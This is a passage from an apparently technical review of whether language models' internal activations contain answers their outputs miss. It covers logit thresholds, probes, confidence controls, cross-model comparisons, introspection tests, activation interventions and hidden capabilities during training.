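| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold at 0 | Answer with threshold at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4.0 | YES | YES |
| True | 3.5 | YES | YES |
| True | 3.2 | YES | YES |
| False | 2.8 | YES | NO |
| False | 2.5 | YES | NO |
| False | 2.0 | YES | NO |

Every true conclusion has a higher margin than every false one, so the AUC is 1. But a model that outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero gets only three of the six right. The margins average 3.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.66, so the average is about 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The real model had the same offset, but its margins for true and false conclusions overlapped.

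To correct the offset, the researchers fitted a single number, the threshold, and tested it on argument patterns left out of the fitting, as they had with the probe. A threshold of about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labeled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are true. Changing the threshold doesn't change the model, so the information behind the additional correct answers was already in the two logits.

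Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4 percent, mostly for the same reason. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while its AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples also changed how some of the conclusions ranked, so they did a little more than move the threshold. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2 percent. No threshold on the original margins could achieve that, so the extra reasoning probably added computation.

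The size of the offset depended heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and order of options. Accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Beyond about two standard deviations, the answers were no better than chance. The margin's AUC varied much less. A researcher who tried only one prompt might therefore conclude that a model can't do the task when a different wording would have shown that it can.

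The later stages of training, in which developers reward answers that people like, don't fully explain this bias toward YES. The 0.6-billion-weight model already had a large offset before those stages, while the 4-billion-weight model had almost none.

### Three explanations for chance-level answers

When a model's answers are no better than guesses, comparing the margin with a probe can help to show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

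| Explanation | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is misplaced | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| The output direction misses the answer | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
| No answer is present | Low | Low | Neither |

The two-number model from earlier in the report illustrates the second row. Its YES row minus its NO row is (0.5, −0.5). Suppose its final activations are (2, 2) for a true conclusion and (1, 1) for a false one. The margin is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 for the true conclusion and 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 for the false one, so no threshold can separate them. A probe with weights of 1 and 1 gives the true conclusion a score of 4 and the false one a score of 2. The activations differ between the two conclusions, but in a direction that doesn't affect the choice between YES and NO.

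The small model failed the logic task mostly because its threshold was misplaced, and to a lesser extent because of its output direction. To check that their method could also give a negative result, the researchers needed a task that the model couldn't do. They also wanted false statements that didn't sound false, because some of the false conclusions in the logic task were implausible in themselves, which let a probe reach an AUC of 0.817 even when the model hadn't seen the premises.

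They therefore described an ant moving around a grid and asked whether it ended up at a given position, such as (−3, 2). Each false position was the true end of another ant's path, so the position alone could not show that it was wrong. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. The model again answered YES every time.

On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Both are close to chance, so there was little to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues present this as a smaller version of the logic result, but it fits poorly with the claim that most of the answer reaches the output. The probe was 0.204 above chance and the margin only 0.087, less than half as much. When a model can only partly do a task, the output direction may matter more than the threshold.

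Another failure fits none of the three cases. When the 4-billion-weight model had to reply with arbitrary letters, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. The answer was in the output but attached to the wrong letter. No threshold could fix this, but someone with a few labeled examples could reverse the scores.

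### What the threshold doesn't explain

In larger models the probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared:

| Logic task | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the logits. This is right for this task, but the probe's shrinking advantage over the margin is partly a ceiling effect. When the margin scores 0.98, even a perfect probe can gain only 0.02. The probe avoided about two-thirds of the margin's ranking errors for the smallest model and between 40 and 50 percent for the other two. The 4-billion-weight model gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe got 52 of those cases right. The larger models' activations still contained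 some extra information, but few errors were left to correct.

Reading the margin also avoids the problem of replies that contain neither YES nor NO. When the models could write freely, the 8-billion-weight model got 84.8 percent right, compared with 93.2 percent for the 4-billion-weight model, because 113 of the larger model's 1,200 replies contained neither word. When the researchers made the larger model choose between the two words, it got 94.3 percent right.

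A second team found a misplaced threshold in a different task, along with a much larger remainder. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, had models label statements as true, false or unknown given a set of rules. Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 puzzles. The team added one constant to every score for "true" and another to every score for "false", choosing the constants so that the model would use the three labels equally often. On one puzzle whose right answer was "true", the correction worked like this:

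| Label | Original score | Constant | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −5.89 | +3.25 | −2.64 |
| False | −6.18 | +1.55 | −4.63 |
| Unknown | −3.49 | 0 | −3.49 |

The highest score moved from "unknown" to "true". Over all 1,000 puzzles, accuracy rose from 33.3 to 60.2 percent. If the model's scores were unrelated to the puzzles, balancing the labels would still give about 33 percent, the same as assigning equal numbers of labels at random. Just 25 unlabeled puzzles were enough to choose the constants.

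A probe on the same puzzles was 83.0 percent accurate, so the constants closed only a little over half of the gap between the model's answers and the probe. In the logic task, where the smallest model's probe was 89.8 percent accurate, one threshold had closed nearly four-fifths of the gap. Yan and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from distortions that differ between puzzles, which no constant can remove. But the comparison also favors the probe, which learned from thousands of labeled puzzles, while the constants used no labels. The correction depends on knowing how common each label should be, and Pythia-12B, an older model, showed no reliable improvement from it on a similar task.

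### Asking for a letter

When a question has more than two possible answers, researchers can read the output in several ways, and their choice affects how much hidden knowledge they seem to find. In cloze scoring, they use the probability that the model would write each answer, which puts long or unusual wordings at a disadvantage. They can instead show the model all the options, labeled A, B, C and so on, and compare the probabilities of the letters. The model then has to pick from a list, and an option's score no longer depends on how likely the model is to write out its wording.

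Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared cloze scoring with a direction in the activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. They found this direction by averaging the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers over fifty questions with known answers. For each new question, they chose the answer whose activations lay furthest along it. In five models with one to eight billion weights, this method beat cloze scoring by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions.

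The lead was even larger, between 38 and 52 points, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One possible reason is that models learn misconceptions from human writing and give them a high probability, although the models' activations distinguish them from the truth. Another is that the truthful answers share a style, such as more cautious wording, which a direction fitted to labeled answers could pick up. A direction fitted to science questions failed on TruthfulQA, so the successful direction didn't capture a general signal of truth.

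These leads are over cloze scoring, so they don't show that the answers are hidden from the output. The direction was also learned from fifty labeled examples, while cloze scoring used none. A stricter test would let the model choose among lettered options, since a model that picks the right letter has the answer in its output even if it would rarely write the answer out.

### Confidence inside the activations

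A probe that seems to find hidden knowledge may only be detecting the model's confidence, which the output already reveals. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured this effect by training probes to predict how badly a model would guess each next token of a text. In a small GPT-2 model, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the model's errors. The correlation fell to 0.289 after controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the activations. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60 percent of the correlation on average, and between 44 and 76 percent in individual models.

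Size alone didn't determine the remaining correlation, which was 0.263 for Qwen and 0.091 for Llama, though both models have about three billion weights. The remaining signal seems to have little practical value. When the probe and a measure of confidence each flagged a fifth of GPT-2's tokens, the probe caught 14.9 percent of the errors that the confidence measure missed, while flagging tokens at random would have caught 13.0 percent. The probes performed near chance on false but fluent answers from TruthfulQA. They were trained on errors in predicting ordinary text rather than on labeled truths, which may be why they failed where Armstrong's direction did well.

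Confidence can even predict errors better than a probe. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 500 trivia questions a model had answered wrongly. In all five models with at least 410 million weights, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUC 0.02 to 0.10 higher than the best probe's. Orgad's team had earlier found that probes beat the logits on trivia. The results may differ because Orgad's probes did best at the exact answer, wherever it appeared in the sentence, whereas Roy and colleagues read only the first five positions of the reply. Their probes could, however, flag a likely error before the model had written anything, which confidence in a finished answer can't do.

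How much a probe appears to outperform simple methods also depends on which methods it is compared with. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict which of 135 groups of physics questions would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe beat a method based on the words in the questions by 0.11, but it beat a fitted measure of how widely the model spread its probability across tokens by only 0.033, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

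Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that probes for correctness largely follow the probabilities the model gives to its answers. They trained some probes on pairs where the model had given the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and others on pairs where it had given the wrong answer the higher probability. The right answer was always the positive case. On the same test questions, the first group of probes did better than the answers' average log-probabilities, and the second group did worse.

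They also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, where the only thing to learn was which answer the model gave a higher probability. These probes still tended to choose right answers on new questions. This is good evidence that a probe meant to detect correctness can learn to read answer probabilities instead. It doesn't prove that there is no separate signal for correctness, because the pairs gave the probes an easy cue and they may not have needed a subtler one.

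### More than two tokens

So far "the output" has mostly meant the scores of two or three tokens, but a model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked how much information the other logits contain. They showed models a picture of colored shapes and asked a question such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They trained probes to predict details of the picture from different parts of the model.

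A probe identified the color of the object in question 85 percent of the time from the best layer of activations in one Qwen model, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among eight colors. Its accuracy was 14 percent from the two highest logits, which belonged to yes and no, but 84 percent from the highest 30 to 40. The logits also revealed properties that the question hadn't mentioned, such as the object's size. When the probe used only the top 20 logits for each picture, which is all that users of many commercial models can see, its accuracy on color was at best 48 percent.

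A small model computes tens of thousands of logits from about a thousand final activations, and each logit is a weighted sum of those activations. Someone with all the logits and the weights could normally solve for the activations, so in principle almost nothing in the last layer is hidden from them. Whether an answer counts as hidden depends on how many of the logits a reader may use and whether the reader may train a probe on them.

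### When the model writes its own conclusion

An advantage of the yes-or-no design is that every reply looks the same. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write a conclusion from the premises, and trained probes to predict whether it was right. Although the probes seemed to succeed, a simple classifier that used ten visible features of the reply, such as its length, format and completeness, did as well or better. For the 4-billion-weight model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for the probe. These models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so a reader could spot the failures without activations.

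The probes also looked better when the researchers counted a conclusion as right for containing enough of the expected keywords than when two stronger models judged the answers. A keyword count depends partly on the length and wording of the reply, so a probe can predict the mark without detecting whether the logic is right. Even before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe. These results show that a probe's success in this kind of test isn't enough to establish hidden knowledge, though they don't show that the activations contained none.

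### Why did another study find a 40 percent gap?

Gekhman and colleagues found a 40 percent lead for probes on factual questions, which is still the strongest evidence against the view that the output already contains nearly everything. A misplaced threshold can't explain this lead, because their measure, *K*, compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change their order. Visible features of the answers probably don't explain it either, since the study's classifiers did no better than chance when given only the wording.

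Model size doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because the main factual study used models with seven to nine billion weights and the logic study found an advantage of just 0.008 at eight billion. Task difficulty probably matters more. A 40 percent lead is impossible when the output already scores 0.98, but there was plenty of room for improvement on factual questions that the models usually got wrong. The logic prompt also contains everything the model needs, whereas a question about the author of an obscure book requires it to retrieve a fact from training.

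The factual probes could plausibly have been reading answer probabilities, as Yu and colleagues would suggest, because Gekhman and colleagues trained them mostly on questions that the model already answered correctly. On those questions, the right answer would usually have been the more probable one. But for 9 percent of the test questions, the probe gave its top rank to a correct answer that the model hadn't produced in 1,000 attempts. If the ranking had simply matched the model's probabilities, one of the wrong answers that the model kept giving should have come first.

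The output baseline is harder to dismiss. Gekhman and colleagues used the probability of writing each answer, which is a form of cloze scoring, and also had the model rate each answer separately. They didn't show it competing answers side by side, labeled with letters. In the Volvo example, Gemma rated a right answer and a wrong one equally likely to be correct, but it might have chosen the right one if it had seen them together.

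Because *K* is a count of pairs, researchers could test this directly. They could show the model each right answer next to each wrong one, labeled A and B, and repeat the question with the order reversed to cancel any preference for a letter. If the model's letter choices ranked the pairs as well as the probe did, the 40 percent gap would come from the way the researchers read the output. If the probe kept most of its lead, that would be much better evidence that the activations contain answers the model can't give even when it only has to choose between two.

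## Does a probe read the model's own knowledge?

A probe that finds right answers better than any method based on the output could still be picking up something other than what the model knows. Three claims about the information it finds are easy to confuse. Information is *decodable* if a probe can find it in the activations. It is the model's *own* if it depends on what this particular model has learned, and not just on the question. It is *used* if it affects the model's answer. Plenty of evidence shows that information about right answers is decodable. The evidence that it is the model's own is weaker and mostly limited to facts, and the evidence that models use it is weaker still.

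A probe might correctly predict that a model will fail a question about an obscure footballer's birthplace. The probe may have detected only that the footballer is obscure, which anyone could guess from the question, or it may have detected that this model failed to recall anything about him. Even in the second case, the model might not use that signal and might make up a birthplace.

### Random labels

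A flexible probe can learn to sort almost anything, so its success may reflect what it learned in its own training more than what the model learned. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks. If the real task is to identify a word's part of speech, the control task gives each word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 2. A probe can do well on these labels only by memorizing them. A score of 95 percent on the real task is weak evidence about the model if the probe also scores 90 percent on the control, but stronger evidence if it scores only 55 percent there.

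In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used a similar check. They trained linear probes to detect, before a model had written anything, whether it knew a fact. The probes reached AUCs between 0.89 and 0.95 on three models, but only about 0.5 when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the probes were finding a real pattern. Shuffling can't show whether that pattern concerns the model or the question, because a probe that had only learned to recognize obscure subjects would also fail on shuffled labels.

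### What the question gives away

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, report that classifiers reading a model's internals can predict whether its answer is right with about 75 percent accuracy. How impressive this is depends on how often the model is right. On trivia questions, a classifier reading Llama 3's hidden states was 76 percent accurate, but assuming every answer was right would have been 70 percent accurate. Asking Llama how confident it was worked better than either, at 79 percent. The classifier's advantage was much larger for a Qwen model, at 78 percent compared with 57 percent for always making the same prediction.

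The question alone can provide much more information than this base rate. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict Llama 3's correctness from the question alone, using a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million weights. On a set of factual questions called ParaRel, the encoder reached an AUC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for a probe on Llama's own activations. Llama did well in some subject areas and badly in others, so recognizing the subject was often enough to predict whether it would answer correctly.

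When Seo and colleagues tested only on subjects that hadn't appeared in training, the encoder's AUC fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. The gap between them grew from about 0.06 to 0.13, so Llama's activations did contain something extra, but most of the original score didn't depend on it. Another large model would be a stricter comparison than a small encoder, which may miss things about a question that any large model would pick up, such as how rarely a name appears in print.

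*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's choice to refuse a question or make something up from the correctness of its answer. Information about the choice has to be in the activations, because the model computes the choice there. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model may not keep track of it. In that study, activations improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

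### When models fail on the same questions

Ashuach and colleagues made the stricter comparison in *Masked by Consensus*. They gave three models with seven to nine billion weights the same factual questions and math problems. They then trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using that model's own activations for some probes and the other models' activations for the rest.

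A model's own activations gave little or no advantage in predicting its correctness. Another model's activations predicted Llama's and Qwen's correctness about as well as their own did, on both facts and math. Gemma's own activations predicted its correctness on facts slightly better than other models' activations did, but they were also usually the best at predicting Llama's and Qwen's correctness, so they may just represent questions better.

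This could mean that models have no private information about whether they will succeed. However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the math problems, and so much agreement can hide private information. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. They are both right on 40 and both wrong on 40. Of the other 20, A alone gets ten right and B alone gets ten right. Three imaginary probes try to predict whether A is right, and the table shows how many predictions are correct:

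| What the probe detects | All 100 | 80 agreements | 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether B is right, from B's activations | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Whether A is right, imperfectly, from A's activations | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Only how hard the question is, from A's activations | 80 | 70 | 10 |

All three probes score equally well on the full set, although only one detects anything private about A. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes again on only the questions where the two models disagreed. They did not retrain the probes, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to predict that A succeeds whenever B fails. On factual questions, each model's own activations did better than other models' activations in all nine combinations of model and question set, but on math questions they gave no advantage.

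Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5 percent of the distance between the best rival probe's AUC and a perfect score of 1. For example, when they added a fourth, larger model as a rival, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8 percent of that distance. The distance was therefore 0.034 ÷ 0.068 = 0.5, so the best rival's AUC was about 0.50 and that of Gemma's own probe was about 0.53. The same calculation puts Llama's own probe at about 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

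In the last row of the imaginary example, a probe that detects only difficulty gets ten of the 20 disagreements right, while the one that reads B's success gets none, because the two models have opposite results on those questions. The low scores matter because A's activations can therefore beat B's without containing anything private about A. To show private information, the probe on A's activations also has to beat chance. The low scores are averages over layers. At the best layer, the published figures imply AUCs between about 0.53 and 0.59 for the three original models on facts, which suggests that these models have some private information, but not much.

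The contrast between facts and math makes sense if each model has memorized different facts, while any competent model can detect that a math problem is hard. The advantage on facts also appeared only after the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from retrieving memorized facts.

Aijaz and colleagues compared models on a much larger set of facts, 791,060 from Arabic Wikipedia. For each pair of models, they divided the number of facts that neither model knew by the number that at least one didn't know. This overlap was between 0.75 and 0.91 for models from different families, while the corresponding overlap for known facts was 0.16 to 0.61. The paper's title calls this shared ignorance and private knowledge, but part of the contrast would arise by chance. If two models each fail on 90 percent of questions independently, their failures overlap by 0.81 ÷ 0.99 = 0.82 and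 their successes by 0.01 ÷ 0.19 = 0.05. The models' overlap in knowledge exceeded chance by more than their overlap in ignorance did. The large overlap in failures still means that a probe can predict one model's failures fairly well by learning about another's.

These findings weaken claims that a model "knows" it is about to make a mistake. They matter less for the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who compared answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little information beyond question difficulty when comparing answers to different questions, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same one. When comparing answers to the same question, researchers have to rule out cues in the answer's text, since Villuri and colleagues found that a few visible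 features could do as well as a probe.

Private information about success is also different from knowledge of the answer. If two models recognize Canberra as the capital of Australia, both have that knowledge, so finding the answer in the second model doesn't show that the first lacks it.

### Confident errors

If a model is asked where Barack Obama was born, it might answer Chicago because the name and the city often appear together in its training text. If it is asked about someone it knows nothing about, it might invent a city. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated these two kinds of error. They blocked information from passing from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as based on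 a learned association.

For Llama, the best probe had an AUC of 0.93 when distinguishing right answers from errors that were not based on such an association, but only 0.69 for errors that were. The answer's probability had an AUC of 0.49 on the association-based errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. That conclusion is fair, but 0.69 is still above chance, so the activations contained some information about truth that the answer's probability did not.

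The researchers also tried training the model to refuse questions it would get wrong. It learned to refuse 82 percent of the questions where it had no association, but only 33 percent of those where an association had misled it. Errors from misleading associations were most common for popular subjects. A coder of gestures has a similar problem with a child who expresses the same wrong procedure in speech and gesture, because the child's gestures give no sign of the error.

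Probes also look better when the false statements are easy to spot. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had used statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and then made it harder:

| Statements | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original true and false statements | 83% |
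| False statements that the model found plausible | 77% |
| The model's own answers to trivia questions | 59% |

The last figure may understate what the activations contain. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts, which are probably the hardest cases to judge. They also read the last token of each statement, whereas Orgad and colleagues found that probes work much better on the exact answer. Even so, the 83 percent is a poor predictor of how well a probe would detect errors in text the model wrote itself.

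### Can a model report its own activations?

Some researchers have tested whether models can introspect, that is, detect and report their own internal states. In one test, Ji-An and colleagues chose a direction in a model's activations and labeled sentences by where their activations fell along it. They showed the model some labeled sentences and asked it to label new ones. When it succeeded, they took this as evidence that the model could monitor its activations.

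Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the model could have inferred the labels from the sentences. The direction came from a probe trained to separate ethical from unethical behavior, so a model could label the sentences by judging the behavior they described. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. In another version, where the direction didn't come from ethical labels, a classifier that used only the word representations fed into the model's first layer did about as well as the model.

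In a different test, the prompt made a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and models had to predict how strongly their activations favored the answer they had learned, Paris, over the false one. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome". It predicted how strongly Llama favored the true answer with 50 percent accuracy, compared with 46 percent for Llama itself. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the classifier had 450 training examples and the model had 30.

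The researchers also examined a test of whether models can detect tampering with their activations. One Llama model detected tampering fairly often and rarely reported it when nothing had happened. But it also reported tampering when the prompt merely told it to be obsessed with some topic. It performed near chance when it could choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation, so it may be detecting only that something is unusual.

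An input-only classifier can show that a task is possible without access to the activations, but the model may have done it another way. A probe may be able to read an internal state that the model fails to report. Still, researchers who use probes should compare their results with an input-only classifier's too, because if the classifier can reproduce a result from the question alone, hidden knowledge isn't needed to explain it.

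### Writing the answer in

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, as Yonatan Belinkov warned in a 2022 review of probing. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the model didn't successfully use a value that a probe could decode. On the trials where the model gave a wrong value, the probe found the right one 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

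To study use, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the same activations. A knowledge probe predicted the right option, and a prediction probe predicted the option that the model would choose. They then made the smallest change to the activations that would give the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe. For a single option, ignoring constants, the new activations are

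*h′* = *h* + *w* (*k* − *p*) ÷ (*w* · *w*),

where *k* and *p* are the scores from the knowledge and prediction probes, and *w* is the list of the prediction probe's weights. Suppose *h* is (−2, 3), the prediction probe reads only the first number and the knowledge probe reads only the second. Then *p* is −2 and *k* is 3, so the model is likely to reject an option that the knowledge probe favors. With *w* = (1, 0), the new activations are (3, 3), and the model should now favor the option too.

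With changes at six layers, accuracy rose in every case below, though by very different amounts:

| Questions | Model | Before | After | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Bias about age | Llama | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Bias about age | Qwen | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Arithmetic word problems | Llama | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
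| Arithmetic word problems | Qwen | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |

On four of the five general-knowledge tests Park and colleagues used, the knowledge probe's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the model's own, leaving almost nothing to correct. These were multiple-choice tests, so Gekhman's 40 percent gap might also be smaller if the models saw the competing answers side by side. The evidence is only indirect, because Gekhman's questions were about more obscure facts.

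### What a changed answer proves

The increases show that the prediction probe's directions can affect the model's choice. They don't show that the model normally uses the knowledge probe's directions, or that the knowledge probe read the model's own knowledge. The method writes the knowledge probe's verdict into the part of the activations that predicts the choice. Accuracy would also have risen if the verdict had come from an answer key.

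The bias questions show how a probe might outperform the model without extra knowledge of any particular question. On about half of them, the right answer is that the prompt doesn't give enough information. Llama chose this answer only 13 to 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 to 51 percent for the probe. The probe could have gained some of its advantage just by learning how common this answer was, much as moving a threshold corrects a model that outputs YES too often.

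Other results suggest that the probes found something more general. The researchers used probes trained on TruthfulQA to increase agreement between the model's choices and the probe's by 5.7 percentage points on the questions about age bias. The two tests labeled their options differently, so a preference for certain letters or numbers doesn't explain this increase. But most transfers between tests had limited success. When Qwen had to answer TruthfulQA in its own words, the intervention raised its accuracy only from 41.7 to 44.2 percent.

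Researchers can also replace a model's activations with ones from a more successful run. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes inserting activations from a run in which a model reasoned step by step into a run in which it had to answer immediately. This recovered the answer for 17 percent of the inserted activations in Llama and 28 percent in Qwen, so the later layers could evidently turn some of them into the right answer. But the activations may have already contained the answer, because the model had worked through the problem in the first run.

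*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. Its probes could identify parts of the correct solution, but the researchers are suitably cautious and decline to conclude that the model had solved the task internally. They treat as a separate question whether borrowed activations can correct the answer.

Even if changing the activations has no effect, as in Ding and Zhang's attempt, the model might still use the same information in a different layer or in a form that the change didn't reproduce.

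The experiments with children's gestures raise the same question about where an idea comes from. Broaders and colleagues let the children choose their own gestures, but when an adult teaches a child a particular gesture, a better answer afterwards may come from the adult's idea. Park's intervention is closer to teaching a gesture, because the researchers fitted the probe to the right answers before using it to change the model's choices.

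Removing information would avoid this problem. Researchers could find the direction that a probe uses to detect the right answer and then, on questions the model gets wrong, remove the activations' component along that direction. If the right answer became even less probable, and removing components along random directions didn't have the same effect, that would be good evidence that the model had been using the information, but too weakly to change its answer.

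## Does a hidden signal show what a model is about to learn?

If activations can predict learning the way children's mismatching gestures seem to, then among the questions a model gets wrong, it should learn fastest where its activations already favor the right answer. No published study seems to have tested this directly. The closest studies show that a skill can be present inside a model before ordinary prompts bring it out, and that models learn partly known facts faster than unknown ones. But the evidence on facts comes from the models' outputs, and may show only that some answers started closer to being right.

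### Teaching and prompting

When a model learns, its weights change. A model can also improve with the same weights if a better prompt brings out something it could already do. Researchers call this elicitation. Villuri and colleagues did this when they used worked examples to correct a misplaced threshold.

Elicitation works only if the model already has the knowledge. Ye and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model four-option questions about subjects whose names appear just once in its training data. Five worked examples about other subjects raised its accuracy from 53.6 to 63.3 percent. The examples raised accuracy only from 33.9 to 35.7 percent on questions about news from after its training.

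Predicting whether an attempt will succeed is also different from predicting learning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a probe on a model's activations after it had written four tokens of reasoning about a math problem. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of 0.84 overall, 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. The model's weights never changed, so the experiment did not test whether the probe could predict learning.

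Ye and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how activations and output might change with more training. A classifier read the activations for each of the four options and picked the one it scored highest. The table compares its accuracy with the model's own:

| Model size | Rare subjects, classifier | Rare subjects, model | Common subjects, classifier | Common subjects, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
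| 7 billion weights | 75.7% | 53.6% | 90.8% | 86.5% |
| 13 billion | 77.5% | 60.9% | 91.3% | 87.7% |
| 32 billion | 79.4% | 68.2% | 93.0% | 92.2% |

The gap is wide for subjects that appeared once in training and narrow for those that appeared often. We would expect this if a little exposure made a fact readable in the activations and more exposure brought it into the output. But this comparison is between different subjects, and nobody followed a single fact over time.

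The classifier may also have used clues in the wording of the options. On a second set of questions, about events after the model's training, it picked the right option 52.9 percent of the time for the smallest model, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The model couldn't have stored those facts, so the classifier was probably using some other clue, and it may have done the same on the questions about rare subjects.

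### Skills that form before they show

Some small networks first memorize their training examples and only much later succeed on new ones, a delay called grokking. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied this in a network learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They found that the mechanism for solving the task was forming inside the network before its performance on new examples rose. Billa (2026) writes in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* that their measurements of the network's weights, and of the wave-like components it used to represent numbers, predicted the improvement.

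A year later, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a similar delay in a model that generates images. They trained it on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which it had never seen. They tried three methods at different points in training:

- an ordinary prompt
- an exaggerated prompt, with the color bluer than normal
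- an intervention that added or subtracted the components for "blue" and "small" inside the model

The exaggerated prompt and the intervention worked in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps. The ordinary prompt worked in some runs from about 8,000 steps and failed in the others. When the researchers put the finished model's prompt-processing part into earlier versions, those versions could draw small blue circles from about the time the other methods began to work. The model could apparently already combine the color and size but still had to learn to connect the prompt to that ability.

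This is good evidence that an ability can come before ordinary performance, but the ability might be a poor predictor of that performance. In the runs where the ordinary prompt kept failing, the model had the same hidden ability and didn't go on to show it. In a more extreme case, with photographs of faces, interventions could make the model produce women wearing hats after roughly 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still couldn't after two million.

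Billa's own study followed probes and outputs together through training. He trained networks with 405,000 to 151 million weights on eight tasks, including addition, sorting and deciding whether a string of bits had odd or even parity. He saved copies of each network throughout training, and at each saved point trained a new probe to predict the characters of the right answer. He counted a task as learned once the network got at least half of the answers right at three saved points in a row. Just before that, the smallest network and its probes scored as follows on problems of medium difficulty:

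| Task | Whole answers right | Characters the probe got right |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 49% | 87% |
| Addition | 43% | 75% |
| Modular arithmetic | 46% | 79% |

Billa concludes that the activations contain information the network can't yet use. But the columns measure different things, as he acknowledges, and for two of these tasks the difference in scoring could explain the whole gap. The answers in the parity task are the words ODD and EVEN, which have seven letters in total. A probe that could only guess the first letter, but was given the correct earlier letters when predicting each later one, would get six of the seven right on average, or 86 percent. A probe that got each digit right 75 percent of the time, independently, would get a whole three-digit answer right only 42 percent of the time. The modular arithmetic result is harder to explain this way because most of the answers in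 that task have one digit.

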